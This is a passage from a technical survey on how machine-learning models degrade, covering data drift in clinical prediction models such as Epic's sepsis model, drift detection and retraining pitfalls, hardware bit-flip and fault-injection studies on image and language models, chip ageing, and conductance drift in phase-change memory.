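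*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) found larger losses in models that predict suicide risk from hospital records. It measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random patient who has the outcome higher than a random patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Some models trained on data eight years older than the test data had an AUC more than 17% lower than that of a model trained in the same year as the test. A more cautious training method kept AUC almost constant over the years, but its average AUC was 0.808, compared with 0.829 for a method whose performance declined badly over time.

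### Moving a model to another hospital

When a model is used in a new place, the data can be unfamiliar from the first day. The best-known case is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The medical records company Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, well below the developer's figure. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reported that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study.

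The disagreement was partly about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one researcher said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

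The 2021 test shows that a developer's test result may not hold in another hospital. People sometimes cite this case as an example of a model that decayed, but the test compared different hospitals and different definitions, so it does not show that the model got worse with time.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can fit to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The second version had AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, and the first from 0.65 to 0.84. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the second version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the first.

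Even after the local fitting, the score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a single national threshold would have worked badly. It is also unclear from the comparison how much of the improvement came from the local fitting, because Epic changed the type of model and the inputs at the same time. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

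### Detecting the decline

The most direct way to detect performance drift is to compare the model's recent answers with the correct ones. If a model made errors in 10% of 10,000 cases when it was new and in 12% of 1,000 recent cases, an engineer can check whether chance could explain the difference. A common statistic is

Z = (e_new − e_old) / √[e(1 − e)(1/n_old + 1/n_new)]

where e_old and e_new are the two error rates, e is the error rate over all cases together and n_old and n_new are the numbers of cases. Here Z is 1.99, just over the usual limit of 1.96 for significance at the 5% level. With only 500 recent cases, Z would be 1.45 and the same rise would not count as significant. Small declines therefore take many correct answers to detect.

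Repeating such a test every week would eventually produce false alarms. According to a short survey in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, some monitoring systems for medical models use CUSUM control charts, which keep a running total of deviations from the expected value. A single bad week adds little to the total, but a small, persistent decline eventually pushes it past a limit.

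Correct answers often arrive late or cost a lot. The veterans' hospital model predicts 90 days ahead, so nobody can measure this month's accuracy for another three months. In other fields, experts have to label the data by hand. Engineers therefore also use methods that don't need correct answers.

Some methods compare recent inputs with the training inputs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, works on one input variable at a time. For each value v, it compares the share of training cases below v with the share of recent cases below v, and it takes the largest gap. A gap of about 0.19 is significant at the 5% level with 100 cases on each side, and a gap of 0.002 is enough with a million on each side.

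Statistical tests for changes in a model's inputs raise many false alarms, partly because almost any change in a large system is statistically significant, including changes far too small to affect the model. The chance of a false alarm also rises with the number of inputs tested. If an engineer tests 20 independent inputs at the 5% level, the chance of at least one alarm is 64% even if nothing has changed.

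Another type of method estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. A well-calibrated model is right in 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%, so its average confidence estimates its accuracy. If that average falls from 90% to 80%, errors have probably risen from about 100 to about 200 per 1,000 cases. But this works only while the model stays well calibrated, and calibration can drift too. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of models for acute kidney injury that stayed equally good at ranking patients by risk while their predicted probabilities became less accurate.

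A monitoring system can detect a shift in a model's inputs that barely affects its predictions. Clalit, a large Israeli health organisation, uses a model to choose which chronic patients should get nursing follow-up. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that Clalit's laboratories switched to a new test kit for the blood enzyme LDH in 2023, and the monitoring system detected a shift in the LDH values. A simulation found that after 18 months, the predicted risk would have moved by more than one percentage point for only about 1% of patients, because the model gave little weight to LDH. A similar shift in a more important input could have changed who received follow-up.

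Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2024), in *McUDI*, tried to avoid such alarms by testing only the inputs that matter most to the model. They used records of hard drive failures and of job failures in a computer cluster. When the test gave an alarm, they added the data from that period to the training set and retrained the model. This needed about 260,000 fewer labelled samples for the drives and 30,000 fewer for the jobs than retraining at regular intervals, with similar accuracy.

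A monitor that raises no alarm while accuracy falls is worse than one that raises a false alarm. Suppose new guidelines change the correct diagnosis for some patients, but the patients themselves haven't changed. The inputs look normal, and because the model is frozen, its outputs and confidence look normal too. No method that uses only inputs and outputs can detect this kind of concept drift. Someone has to check at least a sample of cases against the correct answers.

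### Retraining and its risks

One remedy is to retrain the model on recent data, but Luu and colleagues found that the data had to be labelled to help much. For the politicians' tweets, extra training on unlabelled text from 2020 raised the old model's score only from 48.4 to 50.8, whereas fine-tuning on labelled tweets from 2020 gave 78.0.

Small shifts may need only recalibration, which adjusts the output probabilities without changing the weights. Kolla and colleagues point out that recalibration keeps the patients in the same order, so it does not change who is in the top tenth and would not have improved the veterans' alerts. They also retrained that model without the inputs that had shifted most or mattered most, but its performance fell by about as much as before.

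Retraining can also introduce new errors. A neural network trained on new cases may get worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In a hospital, it could stop recognizing a rare disease that did not appear in the latest data. Choosing the training period is also difficult because old data may be out of date and a short recent period may leave out part of the year. When Vela and colleagues trained a neural network on three months of weather data instead of a full year, its errors rose and fell more strongly with the seasons. Each new version also needs testing, and in some industries formal approval, before it can replace the old one. Vela and colleagues note that many high-risk industries, including healthcare, have preferred to avoid automatic retraining.

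A harder problem arises when the model's own decisions change the data. Suppose the alert from the earlier example flags 170 of 1,000 patients, 80 of whom would become seriously ill without early treatment, and treatment prevents the illness in half of those 80. The records then show 40 ill patients among the 170. The share of alerts that seem right falls from 47% to 24% because the alerts led to effective treatment. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version will underestimate the risk for such patients. It may stop flagging some of them, and they would then miss the treatment that had been preventing the illness.

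Missing data can cause the same problem. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so its next model learns only from the people the last model approved.

Models can also learn from what staff do. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) shows how a model can predict an illness well by picking up signs that clinicians have already recognised it. The first Epic sepsis model, for example, used antibiotic prescriptions as an input, and doctors usually prescribe antibiotics when they suspect an infection. If doctors then wait for the alert before they prescribe, the model loses the signal it depended on.

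To limit feedback, a hospital can record which patients received treatment because of an alert and account for this when it retrains the model. The most reliable method is to withhold the alert for a small random group of patients and record their outcomes, but this is hard to justify if the alert saves lives.

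## Testing the belief that networks tolerate hardware errors, 2015 to 2021

A network can also give wrong answers because the chip makes arithmetic errors. For years, many engineers assumed that these errors would hardly matter because neural networks have a built-in tolerance for them. Kundu, Basu and colleagues (2021) describe this assumption in *Special Session* and show that it can fail with a fairly small number of wrong bits.

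There were good reasons to expect neural networks to tolerate hardware errors. A neuron often adds up hundreds of products, most of them small because most weights are small, so losing one barely changes the total. Engineers also often train networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. A classifier only has to rank the right answer first. If it gives "cat" a score of 9 and "dog" a score of 4, an error has to close a gap of 5 points before the answer changes. Accuracy should therefore fall slowly as errors accumulate. Ordinary programs lack this margin, so one wrong bit in an account number can send money to the wrong person.

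### Saving energy by allowing errors

If networks tolerate errors, engineers can lower the supply voltage to save energy. At 80% of its normal voltage, a chip uses about 64% as much energy per switch. But at very low voltage, some memory cells return wrong bits and some calculations do not finish within a clock cycle.

In *Minerva*, Reagen, Whatmough and colleagues (2016) used simulation to design a low-power accelerator for small classifiers, such as one that reads handwritten digits. They cut power by a factor of 8.1 on average across five datasets. Shorter number formats cut it by a factor of 1.5, and skipping multiplications with tiny activations cut it by a factor of 2. Lowering the voltage of the SRAM, the fast memory on the chip, cut it by a further factor of 2.7.

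They limited the loss of accuracy to the normal variation between training runs. They trained the digit network 50 times from different random starting weights and got an average error of 1.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. All the power-saving techniques together could therefore add at most 0.14 points of error. Circuits detected likely read errors, and the accelerator rounded the faulty weights towards zero instead of using them unchanged.

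Zhang, Ghodsi and colleagues (2018), in *ThUnderVolt*, lowered the voltage of the arithmetic units instead. They simulated a grid of 256 by 256 multiply-accumulate units modelled on a Google TPU. In a grid that large, even rare errors add up. If each unit makes one timing error in 100,000 clock cycles, the chance that at least one of the 65,536 units does so in a given cycle is

1 − (1 − 10^−5)^65,536 ≈ 48%

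A chip that paused to repeat the work after each timing error would soon use more energy than it saved by running at a lower voltage. Ignoring the errors did not work either, because accuracy fell sharply at error rates as low as 0.1%. Timing errors tend to be large because they often hit the high-order bits of a sum. In a digit-recognition network running at 85% of the normal voltage, one operation in 10,000 went wrong, but the typical error in one layer's activations was about 34 times the average correct value.

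The solution was to skip a product after each late result. The late unit used the next clock cycle to finish its work, and the following unit skipped its own product. Each error then removed one small product from the neuron's sum instead of adding a huge wrong number. The networks' accuracy stayed within 1% of its original level even when more than 10% of operations were late, and the grid used 34% to 57% less energy.

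Other groups tested real chips. *SRAM Voltage Scaling for Energy-Efficient Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that memory for image networks could run at a voltage 280 millivolts lower, which cut the power for each memory access by a factor of 2.6. For *MATIC*, researchers built a chip and trained the network to adapt to the errors the chip's memory made at low voltage, which reduced total energy use by a factor of 3.3. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* describes a more general method, which adds random bit errors to the weights during training and limits how large any weight can become.

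An accelerator's main memory stores bits as electrical charge that leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it, usually every 64 milliseconds. Refreshing less often saves energy but causes bit flips, and the amount that can be saved depends on which bits flip. Kundu and colleagues injected such flips into 8-bit whole-number weights and found the sign bit the most sensitive. In the usual format for such numbers, flipping that bit changes 3 into −125. In a network that classifies pictures of clothing, 40 sign-bit flips per layer lowered accuracy by 1–2%. Twenty flips among the weights of a single output neuron also reduced accuracy, while twenty in a part of the memory that held no output weights had almost no effect.

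### How researchers inject faults

Engineers had prepared the network or the chip for errors in these low-voltage designs. Researchers use fault injection to see what happens without that preparation. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* that researchers can inject faults at several levels of detail.

At the circuit level, a program simulates the chip's internal registers or gates and flips a bit in one of them. This is accurate but very slow. Simulating a single image for *ThUnderVolt* took eight hours on a 40-core server. The method also requires the chip's internal design, which manufacturers rarely publish for their newest products.

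In instruction-level fault injection, the network runs on a real GPU, and a tool flips a bit in a register while one instruction executes. Registers hold memory addresses as well as data, so the flip can cause crashes or wrong answers.

Tests at the level of tensors (arrays of numbers, such as all the weights of a layer) use software to flip a bit in a weight or an activation. This is fast and works with any chip, but it leaves out errors in addresses and control signals.

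In all of these methods, the researcher decides what a fault looks like. In a beam test, physics decides. Researchers put a working chip in a beam of neutrons, which imitates cosmic-ray showers on the ground, or of protons, which imitates conditions in orbit. They run a network and count the errors. Dividing the number of errors N by the number of particles per square centimetre Φ gives the chip's cross-section, the size of the target it presents to the particles:

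σ = N / Φ

Suppose a chip makes 100 errors after exposure to 10^10 neutrons per square centimetre. Its cross-section is 10^−8 square centimetres. At sea level in New York, about 13 high-energy neutrons pass through each square centimetre per hour, so the chip would make 1.3 × 10^−7 errors per hour, or 130 FIT (errors per billion hours). A few hours in a beam can produce as many errors as thousands of years of natural exposure, but the test does not show which transistor a particle hit.

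### Four image networks

Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) ran a large fault injection study on four image classifiers in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*. ConvNet has five layers and chooses among 10 categories. AlexNet and CaffeNet have eight layers, NiN has twelve, and all three choose among 1,000 categories. The researchers simulated an accelerator and flipped one bit per run, with 3,000 runs for each storage element in the arithmetic units. They counted a silent data corruption whenever the network's top answer changed.

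Most bit flips did not change the network's answer. In AlexNet with 32-bit floating-point numbers, only 0.38% of flips in the arithmetic units changed it. In a bit-by-bit comparison on NiN, all the harmful flips were in the high exponent bits.

The number format greatly affected how often a bit flip changed a network's answer. Some accelerators use fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of bits before and after the binary point. Li and colleagues tested two 32-bit fixed-point formats on CaffeNet, one with 21 bits before the point, which holds values up to about 2 million, and one with 5, which holds values up to 32. Flipping bit 30 changed the answer in 26.65% of runs with the wider-range format and 0.22% with the narrower-range one. That bit is worth 2^20, or about a million, in the first format and 16 in the second.

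The table shows the estimated rate of silent errors from the arithmetic units, in FIT.

| Number format | Largest value | AlexNet | NiN | ConvNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.76 |
| FP16 | 65,504 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.91 |
| 32-bit fixed point, wide | about 2 million | 0.42 | 0.54 | 2.45 |
| 32-bit fixed point, narrow | 32 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1.73 |
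| 16-bit fixed point | 32 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.84 |

The wide fixed-point format did worst, although floating point covers a far larger range. This is probably because an error in any of about eleven of its bits can push a value well beyond anything the network normally produces, while in a floating-point number slightly below 1 only an error in the top exponent bit can. ConvNet did badly in every format, which Li and colleagues attribute to its small number of layers and lack of normalisation.

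Errors in the accelerator's memory buffers did more harm than errors in its arithmetic units, because the buffers hold more bits and the chip reads each value many times. Li and colleagues estimated their rate as

FIT = raw FIT per megabit × megabits × share of flips that change the answer

The largest buffer in their design holds 784 kilobytes, or 6.125 megabits. They assumed 20.49 FIT (failures per billion hours) per megabit, which gives about 125 bit flips per billion hours. About 70% of the flips changed the answer in ConvNet, so flips in this buffer would cause wrong answers at a rate of 87 FIT. In AlexNet only 0.16% did, for a rate of 0.2 FIT. They cite the car safety standard ISO 26262 as suggesting a limit of less than 10 FIT for the whole chip.

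### How an error disappears or grows

An error has to get through several steps before it can change an answer. Suppose a chip adds up products in a 32-bit running sum, then divides the sum by 256 and rounds it to an 8-bit number. A flip in bit 3 changes the sum by 8, which is about 0.03 after the division, so rounding nearly always removes it. A flip in bit 14 changes the 8-bit result by 64, a quarter of its range. *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator* (2024) reports that rounding removes many errors from the grid of arithmetic units, while the registers after the running sum pass errors on more often.

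The total then goes through the activation function, which was ReLU in all four image networks. ReLU replaces negative totals with zero, so if an error changes a total from −5 to −500, the output is still 0. If the error changes it to +500, the output is 500 instead of 0. Max pooling then keeps only the largest value in each small group. In a group of 7, 3, 2 and 1, changing the 2 to 5 has no effect, but changing it to 500 makes the output 500.

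Some networks also have normalisation layers, which divide each value by a measure of how large it and its neighbours are. A huge wrong value makes the divisor large, which shrinks that value but also the correct values next to it. AlexNet and CaffeNet normalise after their first two layers, and errors in those layers rarely changed the network's answer.

In AlexNet, ReLU and pooling removed about 84% of errors before the last layer. Only about 5.5% of the errors that reached it changed the top answer. Errors in the final, fully connected layers did more damage because they pass through fewer steps and each one spreads at once to every neuron in the next layer.

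The old belief therefore holds for the average bit flip but fails for the few flips that produce very large numbers. When AlexNet ran in FP16, 80% of the errors that changed its answer pushed a value outside the normal range for its layer, compared with about 10% of the harmless errors. Summing many small terms protects a neuron against losing one of them, but not against a wrong term much larger than all the others combined.

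*Entropy-Based Modeling for Estimating Soft Errors Impact on Binarized Neural Network Inference* (2020) studied networks that store numbers in only one or two bits. Soft errors, which are transient faults caused by radiation, had a negligible effect on average, but in the worst case, with 100 multi-bit upsets, accuracy dropped by 19.25%.

### A stuck cell in the grid

A permanent fault in a grid of multiply-accumulate units can cause an error every time data pass through the broken unit. Kundu and colleagues report that AlexNet needs about 714 million multiplications to classify one image. If these are spread evenly over 65,536 units, each unit performs about 10,900, so a single stuck unit can corrupt thousands of products for every image.

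The wrong values also end up in the neuron's total, because the cells pass on a running sum. The grid in *ThUnderVolt* multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds the products in a 24-bit sum. No product can be larger than 16,384, but if bit 20 of the sum is stuck at 1, the cell adds about a million to the sum whenever that bit should be 0.

*High-level Modeling of Manufacturing Faults in Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (2020) found that the chance of a wrong output rose with the significance of the stuck bit and as the network grew from one layer to five. In the study of image networks, the shallowest network was the most fragile, but that study tested one-off errors. A one-off error in an early layer can disappear in later layers, whereas a stuck cell adds new errors in every layer.

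Kundu and colleagues propose sorting faulty cells by the bits they affect. A fault that reaches only the low-order bits does little harm as long as few cells have one. A fault in the high-order bits is critical, and the chip should switch that cell off. The manufacturer would test each chip, store a list of its faulty cells, and sell the chip with those cells disabled instead of possibly throwing it away. The list does not include cells that wear out later. Switching off single cells is also harder in a grid where each cell passes data to its neighbours. *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* (2024) suggests keeping the faulty cell in use and adapting the calculation to its known error, without changing the hardware.

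### What protection costs

Error-correcting codes are the standard protection for memory. The common type adds 8 bits to a block of 64, an overhead of 12.5%, and 6 bits to a block of 16, an overhead of 37.5%. The chip reads the small buffers next to each arithmetic unit in small pieces, so Li and colleagues considered the overhead too high for them. The codes also don't protect against errors in the arithmetic.

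A method with lower overhead checks for values that are too large. Li and colleagues ran each network on test inputs, recorded the smallest and largest activation in every layer, widened this range by 10%, and flagged any value outside it. In AlexNet's last layer, the limits would be about −6.1 and 17.4. Flipping the top exponent bit of an FP16 activation moves 0.75 far outside these limits, but changes 0.0001 to only about 6.6, which the check misses.

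The method caught about 92% of the errors that changed an answer. The paper gives two figures for false alarms, about 2% and about 10% of injected errors. Li and colleagues did not use the method for ConvNet or the narrow number formats, because wrong values there look much like normal ones.

Some designs go further and replace any value outside the range with the nearest limit or with zero, so the network can continue without repeating the work. However, an unusual but genuine input could produce a larger activation than any test input did, and the replacement would then change a correct result.

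Checksums protect the multiplication of matrices. Suppose that the chip multiplies the activations A by the weights W to get Y, with a semicolon between the rows:

A = [1, 2; 3, 4]
W = [5, 6; 7, 8]
Y = AW = [19, 22; 43, 50]

The chip first adds up the columns of A, which gives [4, 6], and multiplies this by W. The result is [4×5 + 6×7, 4×6 + 6×8] = [62, 72]. These should match the column totals of Y, and they do, since 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. If a fault changes the 43 to 47, the first column adds up to 66 and the check fails.

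The same method works for rows. The row totals of W are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by them gives 41 and 93. The faulty second row adds up to 97 instead of 93, so the error must be in the second row and first column, and the chip can repair it by subtracting 4.

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiply-accumulates, while the column check takes about 3n² operations. For n = 128, the check adds about 2% to the arithmetic. It misses errors that cancel out, such as when one number in a column is 4 too high and another is 4 too low. It also misses a weight that was already wrong in memory, because it uses the same wrong weight. The row check would find this error if the chip had calculated the row totals of W before the weight changed.

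Rounding also makes floating-point totals differ slightly even when nothing is wrong, so the check needs a tolerance. *V-ABFT* (2026) recommends prioritizing errors in the exponent and letting small mantissa errors pass.

The simplest defence is to run everything twice and compare the results, or three times and take a majority vote. This doubles or triples the computation, which is hard to accommodate in a car that has to recognise pedestrians in real time. It also flags many errors that would have disappeared in later layers. And if the runs use the same stuck cell or corrupted weight, they can produce the same wrong answer. Li and colleagues proposed strengthening only the storage elements that hold the most sensitive bits. They estimated that this would reduce silent errors from these elements by a factor of 100 and increase their area by 20–25%.

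### Language models

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one wrong token can change the rest of the answer.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected single bit flips into three language models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights and tested them on 13 tasks. Average accuracy fell by up to about 5 percentage points. Flips of the top exponent bit did the most damage, as in the image networks. In FP16, they reduced one model's accuracy on a test of yes/no questions from 84% to 63%, while flips of any other bit left it above 80%. Among the formats compared, models recovered best with whole numbers and worst with BF16, which has a wide range.

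The timing of an error also mattered. In multiple-choice tests, the first token is usually the answer, so errors after it had almost no effect. On one programming test, the three models averaged 42.4% without faults, 40.2% when one calculation went wrong while the model was reading the question, and 38.2% when a stored weight was wrong from then on.

These findings suggest defences that need less computation. Huang and colleagues generated the first token twice and started again if the two differed. This detected 82% of the harmful faults, and the first token took only 3.4% longer. It missed faults that corrupted the model's stored record of the question, because both attempts used that record. They also applied checksums to only the most sensitive layers, which account for about 31% of the matrix work, and recovered 80–90% of the lost accuracy.

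Chai and colleagues injected bit flips at the instruction level in six smaller models running on a real GPU. A single flip caused a crash or changed at least one token in 21.7% of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. If each flip independently had a 21.7% chance of doing this, eight flips would do so in 1 − 0.783^8, or 85.9%, of runs. The models therefore showed no sign of tolerating the first few errors better than later ones.

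Most of the crashes came from invalid memory addresses or similar errors that tensor-level injection leaves out. Of the silent errors, 89% came from wrong numbers and 11% from wrong addresses. One bit flip changed 0.2 to about 6.8 × 10^37.

The two studies differ on which layers need protection. Huang and colleagues found that the last three or four blocks of layers were the most sensitive, while Chai and colleagues found that the first layer was the most vulnerable in one of their larger models. The two groups tested different models and counted errors differently, so an engineer probably has to test each model separately.

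### Google's TPUs in a proton beam

Google is studying whether to put AI data centres in orbit, where radiation is much stronger than on the ground. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Trillium TPU in a beam of 67 MeV protons while the chip ran at full power. They expect a shielded chip in the planned orbit to receive about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. The high-bandwidth memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, and no chip failed permanently from the accumulated dose up to 15,000 rad.

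Bit flips were more common. A typical language-model workload had one silent error for every 17 rad, which would be about nine a year per chip, or roughly a million FIT. For every 44 rad, the memory had one error that its error-correcting code could detect but not repair, which would be three to four a year. At one inference per second, the silent errors would affect about one answer in 3 million, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider probably acceptable, though they say the effect on training needs further study. In a training run on 10,000 such chips, a silent error would occur about every six minutes.

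## Networks on worn chips and in drifting memories, 2018 to 2026

Wear causes the first errors in a circuit's slowest paths, which in a multiplier mostly produce the high-order bits. In fault injection and beam tests, by contrast, errors occur at random or where researchers choose. Digital chips take years to age, so researchers have mostly simulated how aging affects neural networks. Analogue memory chips, which store each weight as an electrical property of a tiny device, change within minutes, and several groups have measured real ones.

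### A digit classifier on an ageing chip

Most earlier studies of ageing covered a single multiply-accumulate unit. Sarmadi and colleagues simulated an entire network gate by gate. The network has four layers of 30, 30, 10 and 10 neurons and classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of test images. The circuit has about 1.3 million logic cells in a 14-nanometre technology and uses 16-bit fixed-point numbers.

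The researchers worked out how much each type of logic cell slows down at 21 levels of ageing, at each of two supply voltages, 0.8 and 0.6 volts. They then ran 500 images, 50 of each digit, through the simulated circuit. They left no timing margin, setting the clock period to exactly what a new chip needs, which is 0.185 nanoseconds at 0.8 volts and 0.305 nanoseconds at 0.6 volts.

At 0.8 volts, accuracy was 30% lower at ageing level 30 and up to 70% lower at level 35. At 0.6 volts, it was already 55% lower at level 20. With 500 images, chance can shift a measured accuracy by a few percentage points. These drops are too large to be explained by chance, but small differences between neighbouring levels could be.

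The fall is steep because errors build up from layer to layer. The activation function removed some, so the number of wrong values dipped slightly between the second and third layers, but most errors passed to the next layer. For images of a zero, the output neuron for "0" clearly dominated on a new chip but no longer did at 0.6 volts and level 20.

An ageing level is the percentage of time that the transistors were under stress, so level 20 does not mean two years of a ten-year life. Level 100 means constant stress, the worst case. Because of the duty-cycle effect described earlier, levels of 20 or 30 already include a large part of the total wear.

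### Who is exposed

Slightly lengthening the clock period prevented most of the damage. At 0.8 volts, a 2.7% increase, to 0.190 nanoseconds, kept accuracy stable almost to the end of life. At 0.6 volts, a 3.3% increase kept accuracy up for much longer, though not to the end of life.

This is much less than the 11% slowdown calculated earlier for a 50-millivolt shift at 0.8 volts, probably because only some calculations use the slowest path and the network can tolerate a few errors. Designers cannot rely on this for every network and input, but a chip with an ordinary margin of about 10% would probably have shown no loss in this experiment.

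Wear threatens designs with reduced safety margins, including overclocked chips, chips run at a lower voltage to save energy, and circuits that contain a whole network and are built for maximum speed. The study covers one small network in simulation and does not show that accelerators in service are losing accuracy through wear.

### Using fewer bits as the chip ages

Five years earlier, Salamin, Zervakis and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability-Aware Quantization for Anti-Aging NPUs*, had found a similar sensitivity in larger networks. They simulated an 8-bit multiplier without a timing margin on a million random inputs. After a threshold shift of 20 millivolts, which they say may take only one to two years, one of the two top bits was wrong in about one multiplication in 1,000. Simulating whole networks this way would have been too slow, so they flipped the same two bits at random in software.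 In three ResNets, a common family of image classifiers, accuracy was already unacceptable at one flip per 2,000 multiplications, and it fell faster in the deeper networks.

Their remedy was to have the aged circuit multiply shorter numbers. An 8-bit activation times an 8-bit weight can be as large as 255 × 255 = 65,025, which takes 16 bits. A 5-bit activation times a 4-bit weight is at most 31 × 15 = 465, which takes nine. Carries then pass through fewer positions, so the result is ready sooner. As the chip ages, the operator loads versions of the network with numbers that have been shortened further, or quantised. The weights need no retraining, and making each version took an hour at most.

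The table shows the result for ten image classifiers on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 categories. A shift of 50 millivolts corresponds to ten years.

| Threshold shift | Bits per activation | Bits per weight | Average accuracy loss | Loss of the worst network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mV | 6 | 8 | 0.24% | 0.55% |
| 20 mV | 6 | 6 | 0.45% | 1.51% |
| 30 mV | 5 | 7 | 1.11% | 3.61% |
| 40 mV | 6 | 4 | 1.80% | 6.03% |
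| 50 mV | 5 | 4 | 2.96% | 7.83% |

SqueezeNet, a network designed to be very small, performed worst. The much larger VGG16 performed best after ten years, losing 1.09%.

In return, the chip can run at full speed all its life. Salamin and colleagues calculated that without the shorter numbers, it would need a 23% margin. That is far more than the 2.7% in the digit classifier, partly because they assumed maximum wear in every transistor and timed the slowest possible path, whether or not real images use it. A compromise with a 9% margin and 5- and 7-bit numbers lost only 1.11% accuracy after ten years.

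The method replaces unpredictable errors with a small loss that engineers can measure in advance. But it depends on knowing how worn the chip is. If a chip in a hot enclosure ages faster than the schedule assumes, it will start making timing errors before the operator loads the next version.

Memory on the chip ages as well. The usual on-chip memory cell contains two p-type transistors, and the stored bit determines which of them is under stress. If a cell holds a 0 nearly all the time, one side wears much more than the other and the cell becomes less stable. This is likely when the memory holds weights, because small positive numbers have zeros in their high-order bits. *DNN-Life* (Hanif and Shafique, 2021) proposed small circuits that change the bits before they are written to memory and restore them when they are read, so that both sides of each cell wear about equally.

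### Storing a weight as a conductance

Analogue in-memory computing multiplies inside the memory, so it uses no energy to move weights. Each weight is stored as a conductance, which is how easily a device lets current through. The chip applies an input as a voltage, and by Ohm's law the current through the device is the voltage times the conductance. The currents of all the devices on one wire add up, so all of a neuron's multiply-accumulates happen at once. A conductance cannot be negative, so chips usually store a weight as the difference between two devices' conductances.

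The most widely studied devices are phase-change memory and resistive memory. A phase-change cell contains a material that conducts well when its atoms form a crystal and poorly when they are disordered. A short, strong pulse of current melts a small region, which then freezes in the disordered state. The size of that region sets the cell's conductance.

The atoms in the disordered region then slowly settle, and the conductance falls. This is conductance drift, and it follows a power law:

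G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^(−ν)

G(t₀) is the conductance measured at time t₀ after programming, and ν is the drift exponent. With t₀ = 20 seconds, the share of the conductance that remains is:

| Time since programming | ν = 0.04 | ν = 0.05 | ν = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 81% | 77% | 73% |
| 1 day | 72% | 66% | 61% |
| 30 days | 62% | 56% | 49% |
| 1 year | 57% | 49% | 42% |
| 10 years | 52% | 44% | 37% |

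With ν = 0.05, the device loses about 11% of its remaining conductance each time its age grows tenfold, so it loses more in the first hour than between the first day and the thirtieth.

Drift can change the answer of the Fibonacci network described earlier. Suppose its weights are in phase-change memory and its biases are in ordinary digital memory, which does not drift. For the number 6, the first neuron's products originally add up to 1.5, and the bias of −0.5 brings the total to 1. After a day at ν = 0.05, the products add up to 0.99, so the total is 0.49. The other neuron still gives 0. The last neuron now multiplies 0.49 by −1.32 instead of −2 and adds 1, which gives about 0.35. The result is positive, so the network wrongly classifies 6 as a Fibonacci number.

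If every stored weight has shrunk to 0.66 of its original value, the chip can recover the original answer by dividing each sum of products by 0.66 before adding the bias.

### One scale factor on a real chip

Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2019) tested this correction in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, using a prototype chip with a million phase-change devices. They stored all 361,722 weights of a 32-layer ResNet on the chip, with two devices per weight. For a day they read the conductances at intervals and ran the network in software with those values, classifying small pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories.

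The average drift exponent was about 0.06. Twenty-five seconds after programming, the network classified 93.75% of the pictures correctly. Without correction, accuracy fell within about 1,000 seconds to 10%, no better than guessing. By then an average device still had roughly 80% of its initial conductance. Accuracy fell this far because each layer passes a weaker signal to the next. In a plain stack of ten layers, a 20% loss in each would leave 0.8^10, or 11%, of the signal.

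To correct the drift, the chip measures the total current through some of its columns at a fixed voltage, once just after programming and again later. The ratio of the two readings gives one scale factor for the whole array. With this correction, accuracy stayed above 92.6% for the full day.

A single correction factor cannot remove differences between devices. If two devices have drift exponents of 0.04 and 0.06 and the chip corrects both with the factor for 0.05, after a day the first device's weight is about 9% too strong and the second's is about 8% too weak. After a year, the errors are about 15% and 13%.

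Joshi and colleagues therefore also recalibrated the network's normalisation. Many image networks rescale each layer's totals using a mean and variance saved during training, which no longer fit once the weights have drifted. The researchers ran 2,600 training images through the drifted network and saved new values, which kept accuracy above 93.5% for the day. Using a model of the devices, they predicted that the advantage of recalibration over a single scale factor would grow from 0.9 percentage points after a day to 1.8 after a year.

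Software did everything except hold the weights, so the experiment left out some sources of error. One was the conversion of signals between digital and analogue form, which every real analogue chip has to do. In a separate simulation, 8-bit conversion lowered accuracy by less than 0.05% on CIFAR-10.

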